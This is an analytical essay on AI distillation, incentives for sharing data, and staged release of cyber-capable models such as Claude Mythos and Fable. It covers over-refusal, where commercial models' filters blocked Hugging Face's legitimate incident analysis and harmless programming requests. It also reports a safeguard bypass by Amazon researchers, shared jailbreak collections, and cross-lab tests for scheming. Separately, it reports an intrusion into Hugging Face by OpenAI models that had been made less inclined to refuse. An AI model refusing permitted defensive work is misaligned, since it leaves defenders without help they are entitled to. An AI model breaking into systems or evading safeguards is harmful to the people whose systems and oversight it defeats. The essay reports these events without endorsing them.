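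Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, and in 2026 it changed how its API handles that reasoning. Some customers had to pay for more tokens until they updated their software. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploited, and honest students, researchers and founders have to pass them too.

By October, Anthropic was reporting that its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. It said its filters might block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If those errors were evenly spread, a program that sends 10,000 requests a day could have up to ten blocked.

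The data left after a 99% reduction could still be useful. One per cent of 400 billion tokens is 4 billion, about the amount used to distil R1, although the R1 data included the model's full reasoning and Claude's replies would not. Anthropic's figure also measures how much data distillers can collect, not how well their models perform.

Other defences change a teacher model's answers to make them less useful for training. Allouah and colleagues tested such defences and found that student models did roughly 50% better when training concentrated on the most useful examples than when it treated all examples alike. Generating answers on GSM8K took about 1.6 times as long with their own defence and 2.9 times as long with the leading alternative. Customers would have to wait longer or pay for the extra computing.

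The security agencies recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. This would especially harm honest users suspected by mistake, because they wouldn't know that their answers were worse. Anthropic similarly planned hidden limits on using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. It agreed to make the limits visible after researchers objected, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

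A developer may still choose defences that inconvenience many people. In the example above, stopping distillation raises the leader's earnings from $720 million to $880 million, so the leader profits unless the defence costs it more than 18% of the $880 million. A university researcher who stops using the service may have been paying very little, so losing them barely reduces the leader's earnings.

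### Proposals for policy

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States should sanction developers for industrial-scale fraud, not for distillation. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. It would also protect two or three leading companies while hurting everyone else. Fedasiuk expects stopping the fraud to slow Chinese progress but not end it.

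The White House accepts part of this distinction. LawAI quotes Kratsios as calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. But sanctions for fraud would require the government to show who controlled the accounts, and the companies have published few of their records. Interconnects also expresses doubt that penalties would stop Chinese developers, and warns that a bill in Congress and an executive order could instead make American researchers afraid to use Chinese open models.

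Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, has suggested that letting some distillation continue might help the American leaders, because Chinese developers that rely on it may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. This argument is strongest if those developers depend heavily on distillation, but Xu's prediction of a temporary setback suggests that most of them don't.

The investor Garry Tan has proposed that American open developers distil closed models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains the problem this would address. American developers that respect the closed companies' terms can't train competing models on Claude or GPT, but they can lawfully train on Chinese open models that allegedly learned from Claude and GPT. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for instance, are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects. Hsiao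 (2026) also observes, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that the borrowing goes both ways.

The existing terms also constrain careful developers more than those willing to risk breaking them. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered, "Partly." Interconnects identifies only one prominent case before the recent Chinese cases in which a closed developer restricted a company's accounts over distillation.

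Allowing American developers to distil the leader's models would reduce its earnings further unless those developers paid to do so. If this raised the recovered share in the example from 60% to 70%, the leader would lose another $80 million and no longer cover its training costs. A licence fee could offset the loss, but small open developers might be unable to afford it.

Critics also respond to closed developers' complaints by objecting that these developers trained on other people's work. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg found that many commentators had little sympathy when Anthropic later complained of copying. The Zyphra essay adds that American developers pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which it describes as distilling from humans.

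The comparison with paid experts is weak because the experts agreed to the work. Book authors didn't agree to have their books used for training, so their case is closer to Anthropic's own complaint. A developer that considers it fair to train on books without permission has trouble explaining why training on its model's answers is unfair in itself. It can still object to fraudulent accounts, which is the conduct Fedasiuk wants to punish.

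## Joint projects and shared data with unequal contributions

The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation took Claude's answers without Anthropic's agreement. Even when developers agree to share data, test results or tools, they can contribute very different amounts. How well such sharing works depends largely on whether the group can withhold its results from members that contribute little.

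### Why a party may add nothing to a data pool

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that recognises a disease in scans. Each pays experts to label its scans, and every hospital gets the model trained on all the labelled scans. This is a simple version of federated learning, in which several parties train a model together through a central server, usually without sharing their raw data with each other.

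Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, define each party's payoff as the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of the data it contributes. In one of their examples, a model trained on m examples has this accuracy:

a − 2√(k/m)

Here a is the highest possible accuracy and k is the difficulty of the task. Suppose a is 0.95, k is 1, and each labelled scan costs 0.001. A hospital working alone should stop at 100 scans, because the next one would add slightly less than 0.001 to its accuracy. Its model is then 75% accurate, and its payoff is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

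| | Scans the hospital gives | Scans behind its model | Accuracy | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works alone | 100 | 100 | 75.0% | 0.65 |
| All ten hospitals give 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 88.7% | 0.79 |
| It gives nothing, the other nine give 100 | 0 | 900 | 88.3% | 0.88 |

All ten hospitals gain if each gives 100 scans. But any one hospital does better by giving nothing, because it loses only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy and saves the cost of its scans. The other nine have the same incentive, so the hospitals cut back until the pool holds 100 scans in total, as many as one hospital would have labelled alone.

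If one hospital can label scans slightly more cheaply than the rest, it ends up labelling all 100. Its payoff stays at about 0.65, while the other nine, which label none, get 0.75. Karimireddy and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic free-riding".

They warn that a law could have the same effect. If a government made self-driving car developers share all their driving data, each might collect less and end up with about as much data as before. A law or copyleft licence that requires developers to share doesn't require them to produce anything worth sharing.

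### Rewards that depend on contributions

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to give each party a model only as accurate as its contribution earns. In the hospital example, the server would apply these rules:

- A hospital that gives up to 100 scans gets a model trained only on its own scans.
- Each scan beyond 100 raises the accuracy of the hospital's model by slightly more than the 0.001 it cost. A hospital that gives 150 scans gets a model that is about 80% accurate.
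- Once a hospital has earned the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool, it gets that model.

The server can produce the weaker models by training on part of the data or by adding noise.

Under these rules, each of the ten hospitals contributes about 261 scans, and the shared model is 91% accurate. Every hospital earns the full model, so the server never has to send a weaker one.

However, each hospital's payoff is 0.91 − 0.26 = 0.65, the same as if it had worked alone. The rules turn the entire benefit of cooperation into extra data, which is good for patients but not for the hospitals. If the hospitals could enforce an agreement to give 100 scans, they would each get 0.79. Karimireddy and colleagues set out to collect as much data as possible, so a group that cared more about its members' payoffs would want less demanding rules.

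The remedy can also make possible a project that would otherwise not be worthwhile. If each scan costs 0.04, a hospital working alone would lose by labelling any. Under the rules, ten hospitals could each label about 20 scans and get a model that is 81% accurate. But no hospital would have a reason to start if the others gave nothing, so somebody may have to commit some data first.

### What later work adds

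*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) criticises three assumptions behind this remedy: that parties give the server their raw data, that everyone's data is alike, and that every percentage point of accuracy is equally valuable. The paper drops these assumptions, adds cash rewards and simulates 16 devices training image classifiers together. In some settings, the devices contributed over 10,000 times as much data as under an adapted version of the original remedy.

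Much of that increase probably comes from the suggested formula for valuing accuracy. It makes going from 98% to 99% worth about 50,000 times as much as going from 48% to 49%, which gave the devices a far stronger reason to collect data. The devices also followed the formula automatically, so the simulation doesn't show how companies would respond.

Differences between parties' data can make cooperation harder. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each need a model that handles two kinds of case. 98% of Alice's cases are of one kind, and 98% of Bob's are of the other. If they label one case each, they have a 96% chance of covering both kinds. If Bob labels nothing, Alice has to continue until one of her rare cases turns up, which takes about 50 cases on average. This can still be an equilibrium,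 because Bob already gets what he needs and Alice wouldn't if she labeled fewer cases.

Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner decide how much data each party should contribute and pay each party exactly what its data cost. The parties then have no reason to misreport what kind of data they have, but someone has to provide the money.

Paying parties what their data is worth raises another problem. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies it by comparing two payment schemes. One of them, Shapley payments, rewards a party for the average amount its data adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined. This matches rewards to contributions, but it leads parties to collect too much data, because it partly rewards them for what their data would have added to a much smaller pool. If the parties' data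 differ, some may also do better by leaving.

Externality payments instead reimburse each party's costs and charge each party according to how much it benefits from the pool. They produce the largest total benefit, and under mild conditions no party does better by leaving. However, some parties receive less than their contributions would earn under the Shapley scheme, so a group may have to choose between rewarding its members fairly and maximizing the total benefit.

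Parties may also fake their contributions. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, point out that a party can increase its reward by submitting duplicated or noisy data. Their scheme scores each dataset on test data that the parties haven't seen, so a party can expect the highest reward if it submits its data truthfully.

### Pooling data with a competitor

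A company that pools data with competitors may lose customers when their models improve, whereas hospitals may not mind if other hospitals' models improve. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes distributing the pooled data so that every company's accuracy rises by the same percentage.

Suppose a large travel site recommends the right hotel 40% of the time and a small one 30% of the time. With all the data, the large site would reach 44%. The small site gets just enough data to reach 33%, so both improve by a tenth. Customers in the model choose between sites according to the ratio of their accuracies, which stays the same, so neither site takes customers from the other, and both sell more.

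This contract is deliberately asymmetric. The small site shares all its data and gets only some of the large site's, but the large site would have less reason to join if it had to share everything. The leader in Mladenovic and colleagues' release game had no such way to limit what each rival received.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract by dividing 20,000 hotel booking records from Expedia among two to ten imaginary companies. Profits rose by 8% when two very unequal companies had an easy prediction task, and by up to 68% when many similar companies had a hard one. A company that hid some of its data gained at most 0.04%, or 1.4% if a second company did the same.

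All the records came from one company's website, so the imaginary companies had similar data. Real competitors may have different kinds of customers, and would also need someone they all trusted to hold the data.

### What leading developers share with each other

The leading AI developers' best-known agreements cover safety and security, not training data. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Both companies temporarily relaxed some safeguards for the tests.

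Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI tested whether Claude followed higher-priority instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards, made things up, or schemed. Claude often declined to answer when it might have been wrong. Each company gave the other access to its models and got an expert outside check in return, but both kept their weights, training data and methods private. Other developers could read the published findings without submitting a model.

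Relations between Anthropic and OpenAI were otherwise poor. That same month, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. But a direct exchange doesn't require much trust, because each company can see what it is getting and refuse to take part again.

It is harder to see who is contributing in a larger group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, has six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed them in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describe:

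- **Flaws**, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Each member chooses what to report, receives what the others report, and keeps its models and training methods to itself. The Forum says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. This account doesn't show whether all six contribute equally. A member with a small security team could learn a lot from the others and have little to report.

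Sharing is voluntary, and companies may still see risks in it. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. The commercial risk is probably greatest for dangerous capabilities, because a report could reveal a company's progress to its rivals, as in Ding's analysis, whereas reporting a jailbreak reveals much less.

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese developers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. They were being more open with each other to keep outsiders from copying their models.

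### Projects that anyone can use

Unlike the Forum, a fully open project can't limit its benefits to members. The research institute Ai2 publishes the weights, code and training data of its OLMo models. Much of the data comes from Dolma, a large text collection that Ai2 also released. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports 100,000 to more than a million downloads each for Dolma and two similar collections, C4 and RefinedWeb.

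A closed developer can train on Dolma, copy the way Ai2 cleaned it, or study OLMo's training for mistakes to avoid. It doesn't have to publish anything in return. Ai2 gets recognition and outside research on its models, and it keeps very little of its work private.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclose so little about their training data that outsiders can't tell whether the companies have used Dolma. They could benefit from Ai2's work, but we don't know how much they do.

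Free-riding leads the hospitals to contribute less, but it doesn't necessarily have that effect on Ai2, a non-profit that wants other people to use its work. A company that copies Dolma also doesn't use it up. Free-riding could still become a problem if Ai2's funders decided they were paying for research that rich companies could afford themselves.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched in July 2026, has members but makes its results public. Its more than 30 founding companies and organisations include Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Adobe, Siemens and the Linux Foundation (Evertiq, *Nvidia leder ny global säkerhetsallians för AI*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). About a week after the launch, the Alliance had more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as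 membership tops 120*, 2026).

The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute open tools, models or research for protecting software and AI agents. Members can help write shared standards and advice for regulators while keeping their other products closed. Microsoft, for instance, belongs to both the Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. Google could use the Alliance's open tools without joining, so the main advantage of membership is influence over what the Alliance produces.

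The Alliance has also proposed an exchange called SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses. It would warn affected parties and use repeated failures to develop shared safeguards. Confidentiality may persuade companies to report embarrassing mistakes. But a company that reported nothing could still use the safeguards, so SAFE would depend on members' willingness to contribute more than they have to.

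### Web pages collected without an agreement

Open and closed developers both train on web pages whose owners never agreed to supply them. Developers collect these pages with crawlers, programs that visit websites and save their contents. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. The file isn't legally binding, and publishers have accused several AI developers of ignoring it.

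Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 of the web domains that supplied text for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They chose the 3,950 that supplied the most text and another 10,000 at random. They used archived copies to track monthly changes in each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

Restrictions spread quickly after OpenAI and Google gave website owners a way to refuse AI training in 2023. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that completely barred at least one of the AI or archiving crawlers in the study. By April 2024, 5–7% did. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. Terms of service restricted even more text, including about 45% of C4.

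A site counted towards these figures even if it barred only one crawler, so other developers could often still collect its pages. The next table shows how much the restrictions varied by crawler in April 2024 among the sites that supplied the most text to C4.

| Crawler | Share of text completely off limits |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
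| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

Websites' restrictions on crawlers don't reflect how much each organisation gives back. Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes the pages it collects, yet websites restricted it as much as Anthropic and far more than Cohere. Website owners had to list each crawler by name, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that they often didn't know about the smaller developers' crawlers. Some owners also got the names wrong. On 4.5% of websites, the robots.txt file barred crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but left out the one it uses.

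Website owners have since gained stronger tools. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that lets websites charge crawlers for access. Blocking a crawler is more effective than posting a request in robots.txt, but a developer may still get the same text from someone who has already copied it.

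### Asking for something in return

Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes a widely used set of free licences, proposed a different approach, called CC signals, in June 2025. The signals would let the owner of a collection say what AI developers should do in return for using it. An owner could ask for credit, for money or other support for the collection, or for a contribution to the wider community that produces such material. The owner could also ask that the resulting AI system be open, which would be a reciprocity condition.

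The signals depend heavily on developers' goodwill. Where copyright law allows AI training without permission, a website owner may have no legal way to enforce them. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy works because the server can withhold a better model from a party that contributes too little, but a crawler that ignores the signals can still read everything on a public website. The owner could use blocking alongside the signals to admit only developers that agreed to the terms, but would first need a reliable way to identify their crawlers.

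Stronger restrictions can also hurt people who already share their work. Longpre and colleagues note that some websites bar every crawler because listing the AI companies is too much trouble. Others bar Common Crawl or the Internet Archive so that AI companies can't get their pages from those collections. Researchers lose access too, and more than 10,000 research articles have reportedly cited Common Crawl.

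When publishers restrict the collection of their text, a large company can pay for access, as OpenAI has done through licensing agreements with News Corp and others. Ai2 has much less money, and because it publishes its training data, it would also need permission to republish the text. A publisher that sells its archive to OpenAI has little reason to let Ai2 give it away. Restrictions meant to stop closed developers from taking data for free may therefore leave those developers with better data than open projects can get.

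Developers that began early have another advantage, because they can keep the pages they collected before websites restricted crawling. Dolma's web pages date from May 2020 to June 2023, so a new project that obeyed today's robots.txt files couldn't collect all of them again.

Longpre and colleagues recommend a new standard that would let website owners specify permitted uses instead of listing crawlers. An owner could allow search engines and non-commercial AI but not commercial AI. This would help researchers who keep their data private. It would be less useful to Ai2, because a closed company could download the text once Ai2 had published it. An owner who wanted to help Ai2 but not OpenAI would have to ask Ai2 to keep the site's pages private, and OLMo's training data would then no longer be fully open.

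## Restricted access and whom it delays

When a developer withholds a dangerous AI model but others publish theirs, it delays only the people who have no other way to get a comparable model. Those people may be defenders more often than attackers. A website has a similar problem when it blocks one company's crawler, because that company can still get the text from someone else's copy.

Commey analyses this problem for AI models that people can use to cause or prevent harm. For example, if a model finds a flaw in a program, an attacker can exploit the flaw and the program's maintainers can fix it.

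### How long each group waits

If a developer gives only selected customers access to such a model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute, and so do the many defenders the developer didn't select. They might build one, steal one, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or download a rival's weights.

Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute after a random time, and that its chance of finding one in the coming week doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. If a group's rate is λ a year, it waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline example, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43, about four and a half months longer. Defenders would still find a substitute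 first 42% of the time.

To compare access over the long run, we can add up the time each group has a usable model, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, access that starts after T years and never ends is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. For these random waits, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so a group's average access under restriction is:

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

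At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, immediate release would give adversaries and defenders 2.86 discounted years of access each. Restriction delays both groups, leaving adversaries with 2.09 discounted years and defenders with 1.90, so defenders lose more (0.95) than adversaries do (0.77).

### What a release adds after one year

A government may care more about who has the capability on a particular date. Immediate release gives it to everyone, so release increases a group's access by the probability that the group would otherwise still be waiting. The table shows this increase after one year, with full use of the AI model counted as 1.

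| | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Close to zero | Almost 1 |

Casual misusers are people who would do harm with an AI model only if it were easy to get. They put little effort into finding substitutes, so nearly all the access they have comes from the release.

The table assumes that the AI model is equally useful to every group. In Commey's full calculation, it is slightly more useful to adversaries, which changes 0.39 and 0.50 to about 0.43 and 0.47. A larger difference can reverse the order. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the AI model was five times as useful for attack as for defence, release would add 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

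### When other developers publish

Open releases by rivals make substitutes easier to find. In this model, a group's rate of finding a substitute is the sum of the rates for each separate route. Suppose more rivals start publishing, and this adds 1 to the yearly rate for any group that can use their models.

| | Adversaries' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Extra wait for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
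| Baseline | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 4.5 months |
| Both groups can use the new releases | 0.51 years | 0.59 years | 0.9 months |
| Only adversaries can use them | 0.51 years | 1.43 years | 11 months |

If both adversaries and defenders can use the new releases, withholding delays adversaries by only about six months, but it also does less harm to defenders. Defenders are worst off when only adversaries can use the releases, which could happen if a government or an employer forbids defenders to use foreign models that adversaries can freely download. The House chairmen's proposed bans on Chinese models in critical infrastructure could have this effect.

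The calculation simplifies how a release works. It treats each group's search as independent, but published weights reach everyone on the same day. Some defenders also lack the computers to run a large model, so they may not be able to use the weights until long after the release.

### Why faster adversaries don't settle the question

Even if adversaries find substitutes faster, immediate release may do more harm than good. Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits, then subtracting the harm from attacks and misuse and a one-off loss for weights that nobody can take back. The last column shows how often each policy scored best when Commey varied 13 of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations.

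| Policy | Baseline score | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access permanently | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions immediately | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline, adversaries are the faster group, yet the best policy is to wait 1.72 years before publishing. That is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so the exact length means little.

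Three of the assumptions matter especially here:

- **Casual misuse.** Permanent control was best in 2.5% of combinations when potential misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Safeguards on open weights help with this even though experts can remove them, because many casual users won't.
- **Irreversibility.** The larger the expected loss from being unable to recall weights, the stronger the case for control.
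- **Defenders' reach.** Open release helps more if many independent maintainers use the AI model to protect different programs. As the benefit from their participation rose from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, immediate release with safeguards went from best in 26.8% of combinations to best in 60.4%.

The percentages depend on the ranges assumed and are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges, permanent control was best almost as often as safeguarded open weights (32.3% and 33.4%). With narrower ranges, permanent control's share fell to 7.7%. Nobody has measured the rates, and the baseline values are only illustrations.

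### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first release gives selected defenders the AI model for a period before the public gets it. This creates a real head start only if they finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the period lasts τ years, Commey shows that the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

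Here λ is the adversaries' rate. In the baseline, μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders take almost five months on average. A 24-week head start then succeeds 58% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only 72% of the time. If rival releases raised the adversaries' rate from 0.95 to 1.95 per year, the success rate for a 24-week head start would fall to 49%.

Slow defenders gain little from a long period of exclusive access. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a year of exclusive access gives them an 11% chance of success.

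### Estimating the window for Claude Mythos

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how long defenders should have exclusive access to an AI model. They apply their method to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In the game, a developer first decides when to release its new model. A defender then races to fix flaws before an attacker exploits them, with each making one attempt a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it, or learn how from the published fix.

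Landolt and colleagues needed weekly success rates for each step, which nobody has measured, so they asked five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to estimate them from published test results. The average estimate for writing a working exploit rose from 14% with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, to 26% with Mythos Preview. The estimate for writing a fix rose less, from 24% to 31%.

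The next table adds up the average number of weeks each side needs for a single flaw. It counts one week to ship the fix and assumes the attacker doesn't learn from the fix.

| | Defender ships a fix | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets Mythos Preview | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both get it | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender gets it | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides speeds up the attacker more than the defender. Both save the same time finding the flaw, but the attacker saves about 3.3 weeks writing an exploit, while the defender saves about 1.7 weeks writing and testing a fix. Giving the model only to the defender puts the defender slightly ahead.

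In the full game with two flaws, Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. That head start lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under public release. The defender's gain equals about three and a half weeks of damage from a flaw that no user has patched.

To test this result, they drew 150 sets of success rates from the range of the simulated experts' estimates. Some head start was best in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each of three earlier model changes. But this test used one flaw instead of two, and the typical best length was then 12 weeks. The best length also depends on what each week of delay costs the developer, which they had to assume.

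The 95% reflects disagreement among five versions of one AI system about the success rates, and it depends on the game's structure being right. It is therefore not the chance that early access is right in the real world.

The most important assumption is that attackers can't find a substitute during the head start. At Commey's baseline rate, they would have a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days. The paper also assumes that every defender gets early access, but a real developer has to choose who gets it.

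### How soon open models catch up

Tests of open models give some idea of how long a real head start might last. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

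Mythos Preview was such a large advance that open models might have taken longer to match it. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed.

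By September, Zhipu's newest open model was reportedly about as good as Mythos Preview at building attack tools. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a 168-day head start would have lasted until 22 September. On this one task, an open model may have caught up sooner.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the task. Aspen Digital cites tests by two security companies in which GLM-5.2 did well against the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating attacks and finding flaws, at half the cost. Open models may therefore be good enough for a defender studying an attack before they are good enough for an attacker who wants to automate a whole operation.

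### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

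Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, which makes Glasswing closer to Commey's permanent control than to a defender-first release. But on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released a related model to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5. The Fable version blocked many cybersecurity requests.

Access has since become broader and cheaper. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through verification programmes, and prices start at $8 and $40 per million tokens. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. None of these customers receives the weights, so Anthropic can still end any customer's access.

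Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the best evidence that early access can help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 security bugs for one Firefox release, 180 of them serious. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier found 22 in two weeks.

Mozilla already had systems for testing reports, removing duplicates, checking fixes and shipping updates. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this later work, more than finding bugs, now limits what defenders can do. A small volunteer project could receive hundreds of reports and have nobody to check them. Their argument matches a result in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where the defender's success at writing and testing fixes had the most influence on the outcome. It also suggests that extra maintainers might sometimes help more than extra access.

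Attackers might not have found the 271 bugs during the same period. To measure defenders' head start, researchers would need to know when users installed the fixes and when attackers could first have found the same bugs with another model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable in June 2026

The US government's June 2026 order on Claude Fable was narrower than the ban some accounts mention, but Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone for 19 days.

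On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change.

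The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

If Anthropic is right, the suspension didn't stop anyone from getting the abilities described in the Amazon report, but it took Fable away from everyone, including defenders. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and its test covered only the flaws in that report. The test doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could replace Fable or Mythos for harder attacks.

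Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The company's security team wanted to use AI models to go through more than 17,000 records of what the agent had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but their safeguards blocked the requests.

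To study an attack, the team had to submit the attacker's real commands and other malicious material. The safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, but Anthropic's account of Fable explains how this can happen. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

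Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead and finished the analysis in hours. The attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, also stayed inside the company.

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing their hacking abilities after reducing their usual tendency to refuse. The incident shows that a closed model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. It isn't evidence that withholding models from outsiders fails to stop them, because the attack came from inside a developer.

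OpenAI already had a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access, but admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. A developer that selects defenders in advance can easily miss the next one to need help, which is the problem of reach in Commey's model.

People drew different policy lessons from the incident:

- David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.
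- Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders need open models because attackers ignore safeguards. Delangue's business depends on open models.
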